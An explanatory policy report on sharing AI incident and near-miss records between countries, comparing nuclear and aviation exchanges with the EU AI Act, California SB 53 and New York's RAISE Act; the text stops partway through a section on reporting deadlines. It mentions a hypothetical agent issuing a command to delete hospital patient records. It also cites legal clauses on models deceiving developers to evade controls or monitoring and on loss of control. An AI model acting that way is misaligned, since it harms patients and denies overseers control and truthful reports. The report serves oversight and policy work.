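# Sharing AI incident and near-miss records between countries as evidence of safety culture

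## What shared incident records are meant to show

In an international exchange of AI incident records, governments regularly send one another reports of what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, at companies that develop AI. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities already run such exchanges for power plants and airliners. AI has public databases, which draw mostly on press coverage, and a few proposals for something more systematic.

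Most supporters of an exchange want countries to learn from each other's accidents. A more ambitious hope is that an official in one country could read another country's record and tell whether developers there notice and correct their failures. This is hard to judge from incident reports, mainly because an event goes through many steps before it reaches the official as a report.

### The basic terms

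*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legally protected rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident can occur without a malfunction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam among the harms to which general-purpose AI has contributed, and a fraudster can cause this kind of harm with a system that works properly.

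A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Definitions* add that the event must be unintended. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to tidy its files, and the agent issues a command to delete patient records. If a permission check rejects the command, this is a near miss in which a safeguard worked. If the command goes through but the agent happens to be working on a test copy, the hospital has avoided harm only by luck.

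The OECD's closest term to "near miss" is "AI hazard", an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's term is broader, since a flaw that nobody has yet triggered can qualify. The OECD's explanatory article *Name it to tame it* says the definitions leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Anyone comparing two national counts should therefore first find out what each country was counting.

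Safety culture means the habits by which an organisation notices, reports and corrects its own failures. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). Their 1991 follow-up offered a basis for judging how effective safety culture is in specific cases (IAEA, 1991). Its chapter on "tangible evidence" covers governments, company policy and, inside the plant, working conditions, individual attitudes and safety experience, so a plant's history was one item among several.

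According to an IAEA leaflet, only the surface of a culture is visible, in what people do, and an investigator has to interpret that behaviour to work out the shared assumptions underneath. The leaflet is written for people who can walk around the organisation. A foreign government with a file of incident reports has far less behaviour to interpret.

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, by which states reduce mistrust without limiting what they may build. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the practice to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and in 1972 signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. Both sides wanted to avoid starting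 a war by mistake, and neither agreement required them to give up ships or missiles.

### Warning, learning and showing competence

People discussing incident sharing tend to conflate three aims, but a record built for one can be nearly useless for another.

Emergency notification is an urgent warning to another state about one serious event, perhaps while it is still happening. It depends on speed and on the other state answering. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. The AI version is still at an early stage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that US officials announced plans for an incident line with China in September 2026.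 Such a line would carry warnings of serious events but no information about the many small failures that a developer caught and repaired in the same year.

To learn from each other's incidents, countries need routine sharing, the regular exchange of analysed reports whether or not anyone is in danger. Perset and colleagues say their framework is meant to help policymakers and organisations learn from harms elsewhere and prevent a repeat. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise want a standing forum for shared definitions and routine information on incidents. To learn from a report, readers need to know how the failure came about and what stopped it. The company's name hardly matters for this purpose, so the sender can leave it out.

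A country can also use the same routine reports to show a foreign government that its developers are competent, but then the developer's name matters a good deal. The foreign government wants to know who found the problem, how long it had gone unnoticed, what the developer changed, and whether the same thing happened again. If the sender removes the identities, the reader can't connect a failure with a later repair or relapse. A form designed for learning may not ask for these details. The OECD framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and Perset and colleagues suggest that further guidelines might be needed to collect causes and mitigations from those with privileged access. A country could fill in the required fields correctly without showing a foreign reader whether anybody had learned anything.

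A government has reason to care about the competence of another country's developers, partly because their accidents may reach it. Competition is another reason. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field poorly tested AI because they fear that a rival will do so first. Credible evidence that the rival tests carefully and fixes the problems it finds should weaken that fear, at least a little.

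### Where the idea came from

The first proposals for confidence-building around AI concerned the armed forces. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed such measures as a model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. In January 2021, the CNAS paper proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which is one of the two origins of incident sharing as an AI confidence-building measure.

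Horowitz and Scharre, however, used "incident" in a different sense. They took the 1972 naval agreement as their model and meant encounters between one country's autonomous ships or aircraft and another country's forces. Their agreement would set rules of behaviour for these encounters, but it would not require countries to share records of their own failures. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries and possibly a hotline.

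Another proposal in the same CNAS paper comes closer to showing competence. Militaries could publish how they test AI systems without revealing what the systems can do. The paper identifies two problems. A government might claim to run tests that it does not run. And if the sharing worked, an adversary would learn to test better and end up with more reliable weapons. Both problems also apply to incident records. In particular, a good explanation of a failure also teaches others how to prevent it.

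The other origin is a 2023 workshop that Shoker and Reddie wrote up with colleagues. OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Incident sharing was one of the six measures they identified. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, their summary of the work, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) say they hoped to extend the earlier thinking from military systems to civilian ones.

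Shoker and colleagues observed that the existing public databases consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. Participants suggested a comparable database for international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps with a focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. The arrangement could be as simple as an informal meeting between companies, or it might need a multilateral body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Either way, somebody would have to pay for a trustworthy third party with enough staff to check the submitted reports.

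The participants said they had not settled which model behaviours count as an incident. They thought a new and dangerous capability might belong in a different category from large-scale misuse such as a spam campaign. They also said they did not know why a country or company would take part, or how to ensure accurate reporting while respecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

These ideas came from a workshop, and nobody had tried them. Shoker and colleagues argue for incident sharing because it could prevent accidents and because they expect openness in general to build trust. Their proceedings list incident sharing under communication and coordination, separately from the measures for observation and verification. The stronger claim, that a government could judge foreign developers by their incident records, requires a separate argument.

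### From an event to a foreign judgement

The argument that shared incident records show safety culture depends on several steps. When an event occurs, such as the hospital agent's attempt to delete patient records, developers detect it, report it, analyse it and fix the cause. A foreign reader sees part of this process and judges the whole from it.

If a developer's agents do nothing alarming all year, the developer may have built them well, had few customers, or been lucky.

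Next, someone has to notice the near miss. The hospital lost no data, so no patient complains and no newspaper calls, and the rejected command is a line in a log that a person or a program must look for. The IAEA's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses to Enhance Safety Performance* (2005) warned that the nuclear industry's improving headline indicators could hide many minor events and near misses. AI adds another difficulty because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, developers often discover what a model can do only through further testing after training. An engineer may therefore see odd behaviour in the log without recognising it as unusual.

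Then the engineer has to tell a manager, and the company has to tell the government. Either may keep quiet out of fear of blame or of a lawsuit, or because the definition is so vague that the event seems not to qualify. The share of events that survive both detection and reporting is the reporting rate, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it:

recorded events = events that occurred × share detected × share of those reported

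Two hypothetical developers each send in 30 reports in a year. The first had 50 events, detected 80% of them and reported 75% of those it detected. The second had 300 events, detected 20% and reported half of those. A foreign reader cannot recover these differences from the counts. With other figures, the more honest developer would look worse, which is the reporting paradox. The contents of the reports may help, since thirty small near misses that a developer's own monitoring caught suggest a different company from thirty accidents that customers found first.

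Analysis can miss a cause even when everyone is honest. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system at first mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The commander of a second ship nearby had correctly worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted the system over his own judgement. An investigator who looked only at the Aegis error might recommend better software, which would not have fixed the commander's reason for staying silent. The hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it wrote "agent issued wrong command" and never asked why an agent that tidies files could reach patient records.

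The repair can also be too narrow. The developer might block that one command but leave similar ones open, or correct the hospital's version but not those of other customers. A report that lists the problem only as "fixed" doesn't show whether the repair covered these other cases.

Foreign readers see only part of a country's incident records, because the government sharing them will have removed secret and commercially sensitive material and may have picked the cases that flatter it. Readers have to generalise from these reports to everything that is missing, and their conclusions will partly depend on what they already think of the country. A suspicious official can take a frank report as proof of incompetence and a report with few problems as proof of concealment. The record then no longer works as evidence, because nothing it could contain would change the official's mind.

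### Why private software is harder than warships

A navy that reports a collision is describing its own ship, crew and orders, but governments own few of the most capable AI systems. Shoker and colleagues note that most developers of foundation models are outside government, and that officials may struggle to give assurances abroad if they do not know what capabilities exist within their own borders. A government that vouches for an incident record is therefore often passing on what a company has chosen to tell it. The foreign reader has to trust both the company's candour and the government's ability to check what it was told.

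Outside observation also helps less. According to the CNAS paper, one attraction of rules for autonomous ships was that other countries could watch how a vessel behaved even though they could not read its code. But they cannot watch a failed test inside a company's data centre. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more generally that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

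Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found critics who object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it shows which arrangements will not transfer. One study in the review, on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, found that the more complex the safety technology was, the more trust the partners needed before they could share it, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing incident records, which is supposed to create trust, may therefore require a fair amount of it first. Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so countries can share the first and withhold the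 second. This works for testing methods but less well for incident reports, which often have to describe what the model was able to do.

General-purpose use also makes events hard to count. A fault in one type of warship concerns only the navies that sail it, but the same AI model may answer customers' questions for a bank, write software for an airline and sort files for a hospital, in dozens of countries at once. One flaw can surface in all of them on the same day. One country might record the effects as a single incident with a thousand victims, while another records a thousand incidents.

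A fault can also cause harm outside the country where it arose. Suppose a company in one country trains a model, a firm in a second country builds a scheduling product on it, and the product fails in a third country's hospitals. The third country sees the harm but has no access to the model. The second has the product's logs. Only the original developer can find the flaw, and it may never learn of the failure. All three governments could then submit honest records, and the record from the country where the fault arose would show the least evidence of a problem.

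## How nuclear power and aviation exchange incident records

Nuclear regulators have exchanged incident reports since around 1980, and countries have taken part in each other's air accident investigations for even longer. Both industries set up these exchanges to help operators avoid repeating each other's accidents, not to let governments assess one another. A careful official can still draw some conclusions from the resulting reports.

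### How a nuclear event reaches other countries

The main nuclear exchange is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), run jointly by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). According to the agencies' joint report, *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the NEA established the system in 1978, OECD countries formally approved it in 1981, and the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes in 1983. The IAEA's overview page, *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, gives 1980 as the starting year and counts 37 participating countries in 2022. According to the NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015), the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave the project early momentum.

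The 1983 extension brought in the Soviet Union and some of its allies, and American officials hesitated to join the wider system. They wanted assurance that the newcomers would share fully, because they thought it unfair to hand over the results of costly analysis and get nothing back. Countries negotiating an AI incident exchange will probably face the same complaint.

Each country names a national coordinator, often at the nuclear regulator or a technical organisation that works for it. Reporting is voluntary. Coordinators submit reports on events they consider to be of international interest, and the guidelines call for events that are significant for safety or that others can learn from.

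In Belgium, events go through several stages of selection before they reach the IRS. The plant operator first reports an event to the regulator under national criteria. Bel V, the regulator's technical support organisation, screens the report. A committee there decides whether the event deserves in-depth analysis, checks the result, and decides whether to send it to the IRS. In Canada, according to NEA, operators must report even quite minor events to the regulator, which also keeps inspectors at every plant, but the country has committed to reporting only significant events to the IRS. A reader abroad therefore sees only the more significant events from a much larger national record.

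For urgent matters, the coordinator can circulate a short preliminary report within a month of the event. The main report that follows describes the plant and the event, assesses the direct causes and the actual and possible consequences, and sets out the corrective actions and lessons learned. It includes a root cause analysis if there is one. The coordinator can add a follow-up report if more information turns up, and can write a single generic report when several events point to the same underlying problem.

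Every report also carries codes from an IAEA manual, so that readers can search the database for problems such as failures of self-checking or procedure compliance. IAEA staff review the coding to make it more consistent, but the codes still depend on how far the original investigation went. If a pump fails because of a manufacturing defect and the investigators stop there, the event counts as an equipment problem. It also counts as a management problem if they go on to ask why nobody caught the defect and find a poor maintenance programme. A country that investigates thoroughly can therefore appear to have worse management than one that doesn't.

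The coordinators meet once a year and choose topics for further study. A European Union clearinghouse in the Netherlands produces its own studies from the reports. About every three years, the two agencies publish a summary called the Blue Book. For the 2015–2017 edition, experts sorted all the reports from those years into three groups (human performance, equipment, and management and oversight) and looked for lessons in each.

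One of their findings concerns old maintenance procedures that contain small errors. Experienced workers work around the errors, while newcomers follow the text. A single plant could easily blame the newcomer. Comparing reports from many plants makes the fault in the written procedure easier to see.

### Who may read the reports

The IAEA and NEA give users passwords to the incident records according to their need to know. According to the IAEA, plant operators, regulators and technical support organisations have access, but the general public does not. The two agencies argue that this restriction encourages openness, since a plant can describe its mistakes in detail without the press reporting them.

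The annual meetings follow similar rules. In the information sheet for the October 2023 *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*, the IAEA and NEA asked speakers to focus on corrective actions and lessons. The organisers would give the presentations only to participants, whose governments could share them within their own countries for official purposes. One session was open only to the national coordinators and their alternates.

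The people who see the detailed incident reports are mostly engineers and inspectors. They are well placed to judge whether a foreign plant's staff have understood what went wrong, but nobody asks them to assess the country. The officials who must decide how far to trust that country may never see the reports. An AI exchange meant to reassure governments would need a way for technical readers to pass their judgement on to those officials.

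In 1990 the two agencies developed a separate tool, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), to show the public and the press how serious an event was. Countries have set their own thresholds for INES reports too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the IAEA 32 reactor-related INES reports between February 1993 and September 2001. It then decided to evaluate every event reported to it but to send on only those at level 2 or above, unless another country asked for a particular rating. The number of events the United States sent therefore reflects that decision much more than the safety of American reactors.

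Plant operators also have a private channel, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members keep what they exchange confidential.

### What the treaty requires

IRS reports are voluntary, but a treaty supports them. Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that the holder of a plant's licence reports significant incidents to the regulator in good time. Each party must also take appropriate steps to ensure that programmes exist to collect and analyse operating experience, that their findings are acted on, and that important lessons are shared through established channels with international bodies, other operators and other regulators.

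Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is fairly demanding about reporting within a country. It is looser about sharing with other countries, because each government can decide what counts as important. It sets no minimum number of reports and doesn't require anyone to send a given event to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS).

At periodic meetings to review how they are carrying out the convention, all the parties have reported that they have the required programmes. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the IAEA, accepted in *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (INSAG-23, 2008) that the programmes were useful. But it pointed out that events kept recurring and concluded that the arrangements were less effective than they could be. A country's report that it has a programme is therefore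 weak evidence that it learns from events.

### What the numbers can tell a foreign reader

The IRS received 258 reports for 2012–2014, according to the NEA, and 246 for 2015–2017. By the time of the later volume, the database held more than 4,300 reports and was growing by about 80 a year.

No published rate per reactor turned up alongside these counts, but they allow a rough estimate. The 246 reports come to 82 a year, and NEI Magazine, a trade publication, reported 443 operational reactors at the end of 2019. That is about 0.19 reports per reactor per year, or one report from the average reactor every five or six years. The reactor count is slightly later than the reports, but this hardly affects such a rough estimate.

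The figure mainly reflects how selective the coordinators are. It does not measure how often things go wrong at nuclear plants, because far more events occur than are reported to the IRS.

The yearly totals present the same difficulty. They peaked at 231 in 1985, fell to 63 in 2002, and stayed between 77 and 98 from 2010 to 2018. The decline could mean that plants became safer, and NEA does say that the events which can lead to accidents had become rarer and less severe over the decades. It could also mean that coordinators became more selective or that some countries lost interest.

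The NEA and IAEA warn that the number of reports cannot be used to measure good operating practice, and that a rise or fall from one year to the next does not indicate a change in safety. They make no comparison between countries. A government should be very cautious about ranking countries by counts from a new AI incident record when the agencies that run a mature exchange do not rank their members this way.

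A lack of reports from a country can occasionally be informative, depending on how many reactors it has. At the average rate, a country with two reactors would send about one report in three years, and by chance it would send none in roughly a third of such periods, so little can be concluded if it sends none. A country with 50 reactors would send about 28 in the same time. If it sent none, something would be wrong with its reporting, though its reactors might still be safe.

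### Repeat events and thin reporting

The 2015–2017 volume shows that countries were still reporting events similar to ones from earlier years. The agencies infer that plants had not always taken effective corrective action after the earlier events. They call an event recurring if its causes and its actual or potential safety significance are the same as, or similar to, those of an earlier event in the industry.

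Repeated failures come closer to being evidence about safety culture than any count does. When a plant suffers a failure that another plant described years before, someone did not read the report, did not think it applied, or did not finish the repair. The agencies report this finding only in general terms, without saying how many of the 246 events were repeats or whether the repeats clustered in particular countries.

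Even with those details, the record of repeat failures can be misleading, because a repeat appears in the database only if someone reports the failure both times. A plant that hides its second failure looks as though it learned from the first. A foreign reader should therefore ask for other evidence that a problem has gone away.

Weak reporting makes these judgements harder. In his foreword to INSAG-23, the group's chairman, Richard Meserve, wrote that reports from national authorities were uneven and sometimes late or unclear, and that years of discussion about the need for a stronger system had brought no tangible progress. INSAG also thought that countries were wrongly considering whether an event was significant for safety instead of whether its lesson was. For example, a valve that sticks during a routine test may do no harm but still reveal a design flaw in dozens of plants.

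The NEA's 2015 review is more detailed, although most of its criticisms come from a task group formed in 2006, whose findings the NEA reprinted unchanged. The group found that some countries reported only events of high safety significance, while others also reported lesser ones. It also found that language differences and staff shortages delayed reports or made them inconsistent, and that several terms were unclear.

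Its most relevant criticisms concern corrective actions. The IRS had a place to record them, but countries filled it in inconsistently. Readers could learn that a plant had failed and what it intended to do, but in most cases nobody added what the operator or regulator did later. The IRS also had no information on whether other plants with the same weakness had made the same repair.

By 2015 the NEA could list improvements, including new guidelines in 2010 and a database that let countries add follow-up actions. But this option does not ensure that countries use it, and the repeat events of 2015–2017 came after these improvements. The *IRS Guidelines* (2022) have since replaced the 2010 edition.

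In a letter to the head of the IAEA, *Communication dated 21 August 2013 from the Chairman*, Meserve wrote that reports had become more detailed and better at identifying causes, but he was disappointed that some countries with nuclear plants rarely or never submitted them. These countries may still have been reading other countries' reports, which was roughly what the American officials had feared 30 years earlier.

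### How aviation does it

In aviation, foreign governments have a role much earlier, during the investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation.

Suppose a jet built in Brazil and flown by a Kenyan airline crashes in Egypt. Egypt leads the investigation because the accident happened there. Brazil may appoint an accredited representative because the jet was designed and built there, and Kenya may appoint one because the jet is registered there and the airline is Kenyan. These representatives can bring technical advisers, visit the scene, examine the wreckage, take part in reading out the flight recorders and suggest lines of questioning. Egypt sends them a draft of its final report before publishing it. If they disagree and Egypt does not change the text, they can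 ask it to attach their comments.

The Brazilian representative knows what evidence the investigators had and can tell whether they played down a problem with the airline or the airport. A foreign government cannot learn this from an IRS report. The representative also has an interest in the outcome, since a finding against the aircraft would hurt a Brazilian manufacturer. Annex 13 deals with this partly by having several countries with different interests take part in the investigation.

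These rights apply only to accidents and to the more serious incidents that a country investigates formally, which are a small fraction of what goes wrong in the air. A country with no connection to the flight normally has to wait for the published report.

Countries also send standardised data on accidents, and on incidents involving larger aircraft, to ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP). They use a common vocabulary so that investigators can search for similar events in other countries. ADREP entries are good for finding patterns, but they are much less detailed than investigation reports, so they are poor evidence of whether an airline has changed its habits.

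The European Union's rules also cover less serious events. Regulation 376/2014 applies to any safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so if nobody corrects it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours. The regulation also provides for voluntary reports, as the American Aviation Safety Reporting System does. Airlines and other organisations must then analyse the reports and tell the national authority what they found and how they are addressing any actual or potential risk.

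National authorities put the reports into the European Central Repository, where aviation safety authorities across the Union can read them. Officials in one member state can see near misses from another that would never lead to an Annex 13 investigation. They also work under the same law, with the same reporting duties and a common way of classifying risk. A global AI exchange would begin without shared reporting duties or a common risk classification.

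### Learning or reassurance

The stated purpose of these systems is learning. The NEA and IAEA list the aims of the IRS as exchanging lessons, promoting feedback, preventing accidents and informing the nuclear community about safety problems. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. Neither statement of purpose includes helping a government decide whether to trust another country's regulator.

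The IRS may also help countries judge one another's safety. The agencies say that it can give early warning of deteriorating safety performance, and that its reports can help show how countries responded to the safety plan that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. An experienced inspector who reads a neighbour's reports for ten years will surely form an opinion of its safety. But that opinion is a by-product of the exchange, and it depends on a few reports that the neighbour chose to send.

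The nuclear industry relies on visits to show that a country takes safety seriously. In his letter, Meserve presents the IRS as a way to learn from other people's experience, but he describes the IAEA's review missions, in which foreign experts inspect a plant or examine a national regulator, as "a means to show that the commitment to safety is real." He also thought that international scrutiny could give neighbouring countries confidence.

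Japan shows that such a visit can expose weaknesses but achieve little without a follow-up. In 2007 an IAEA mission identified major problems in how the country regulated its nuclear plants. Problems with a regulator are hard to see in reports that the regulator itself helps to select. According to Meserve, no one ever scheduled a follow-up mission to see whether Japan had corrected the problems, and analyses after the Fukushima accident found the same regulatory failings.

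Countries can avoid plant reviews as easily as they can avoid sending reports. After Fukushima, IAEA members expected every country with nuclear plants to host at least one review by September 2014. A year before the deadline, 15 of the 31 countries had not scheduled one. Meserve suggested that a failure to use the review services might itself point to fundamental deficiencies. Such a failure does seem to be a reason to ask questions, though he also acknowledged that preparing for a review takes time and money.

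An AI incident exchange modelled on the IRS would therefore probably help developers learn, if they contributed to it. It would do little to reassure governments unless it included something like Annex 13's right to take part in an investigation, or the IAEA's visits.

### What AI lacks

Even learning from shared incident records is harder to copy in AI than it looks, because nuclear power and aviation already had several advantages when they began exchanging records.

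Many plants and airlines use the same equipment for decades. The IRS reports for 2015–2017 include faults in replacement parts for old models of emergency diesel generator, and any plant with the same model immediately knows to check. Canada's regulator sorts foreign reports by their relevance to CANDU reactors, the type Canada uses. AI developers, by contrast, train their own models, keep the details secret and replace the models quickly. If one company reports that its model ignored an instruction, another may not know whether its own model has the same flaw.

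Lessons about the systems around a model should be easier to apply elsewhere. In the hospital example, the permission check that stopped an agent from deleting patient records would work just as well with another company's agent. An exchange might do best to start with failures of this kind.

AI also has no agreed unit of activity. A reactor-year or a flight means roughly the same thing in Canada and Korea, but an agent-hour could involve sorting three files or issuing thousands of commands and starting other agents to help. An agreed unit would be useful, but it wouldn't make comparisons between countries reliable. Nuclear regulators already have reactor-years, and the agencies that run the IRS still decline to compare countries.

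A more serious problem is that most AI developers hold no licence comparable to a nuclear operator's. The voluntary IRS depends on compulsory reporting at home. Nuclear plants need a licence, and the licence holder must report to a regulator that can send inspectors and demand more information. The NEA treats an effective national system as a precondition for an effective international one. A national AI coordinator that relied on voluntary company reports could not tell a foreign counterpart what was missing. A government that wants a credible exchange should build its domestic reporting first.

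Nuclear and aviation investigators have settled methods for finding causes. The nuclear industry defines a root cause as the fundamental cause that, if corrected, will prevent the event from happening again. Air accident investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and decades of practice in reading them. An AI developer may have complete logs of what an agent did and still be unable to explain why its training produced that behaviour. The developer can block the command the agent ran and watch for a recurrence, but may not know whether this has removed the cause. To check this, a foreign expert would need access to the model itself, and few companies would grant that to another country's government.

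## Choosing which AI events to record

Before governments can exchange incident records, they have to agree on which events to record. They must decide whether to include events that could have done harm but didn't, and whether to include events from a developer's own testing and training as well as from systems that customers use. They must also decide how severe an event has to be and how soon a company has to report it.

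*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to be clear about the outcome they want before they set a threshold. Governments need quick reports of the worst events if they want warnings, but for evidence of safety culture they need detailed records of many small events and can wait months for them.

So far, lawmakers have defined reportable AI incidents mostly so that the reports can serve as warnings. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier developers as reproduced in the AGORA database, the legislature says incident reporting is meant to inform public authorities promptly about ongoing and emerging risks.

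### The definitions in official use

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broader than those in the laws below. It has no severity threshold, and because it mentions the development of AI systems as well as their use, it can cover harm from an event inside a developer's laboratory. The OECD classes near misses separately, as AI hazards.

The reporting framework that Perset and colleagues wrote for the OECD is a common format that does not legally require anyone to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that its form lets a reporter mark the AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and choose among more specific causes such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error.

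The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

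All of these are harms that have already happened, so near misses fall outside the definition. Companies and regulators may also disagree about what counts as serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes assessing that threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither the EU Act nor the American laws define the general term "incident".

Two duties in the AI Act rely on this definition. The first covers high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after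 becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. National authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the Commission, so the Act already provides for some AI incident reports to cross borders.

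Article 73 reports will leave gaps. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a similar proposal for critical infrastructure, where companies would report other incidents under existing cybersecurity rules. A country that built its AI record from Article 73 reports alone could therefore miss a patient's death or a power failure that its other regulators already knew about.

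Article 73 will also probably produce few reports before December 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the obligations for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

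The other duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives its starting date as 2 August 2025. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

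Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days, but companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's terms. Signatories must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for signs of problems with their models. Their reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, which is close to what a reader in another country would want to know.

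California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, alteration of or removal of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
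- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

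Only the clause on deception covers events that have harmed nobody. If someone stole the weights of a company's best model and no harm followed, the company would have nothing to report under this definition. That seems a serious omission, even for a law concerned with warnings.

California requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law prescribes a short form covering the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the form to cover how the developer found the problem or what it changed in response. Filing an amended report later is optional.

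New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

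| Rules | What triggers a report | Near misses | Internal testing | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Any harm to which AI leads | Separate category (AI hazard) | Covered | Each country decides | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system on the market | Not covered | Not covered | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office in some cases | 2, 10 or 15 days |
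| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious harm from a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Outside the Act's definition | Unclear | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | Deception only | Covered, except tests designed to provoke deception | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
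| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |

If an exchange included China, or any other country with its own reporting rules, anyone using the numbers would need to add those rules to the comparison before drawing conclusions.

### When the deadline starts to run

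The deadlines in the table are hard to compare because they start at different moments. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads the Californian rule as covering only incidents that have definitely taken place.

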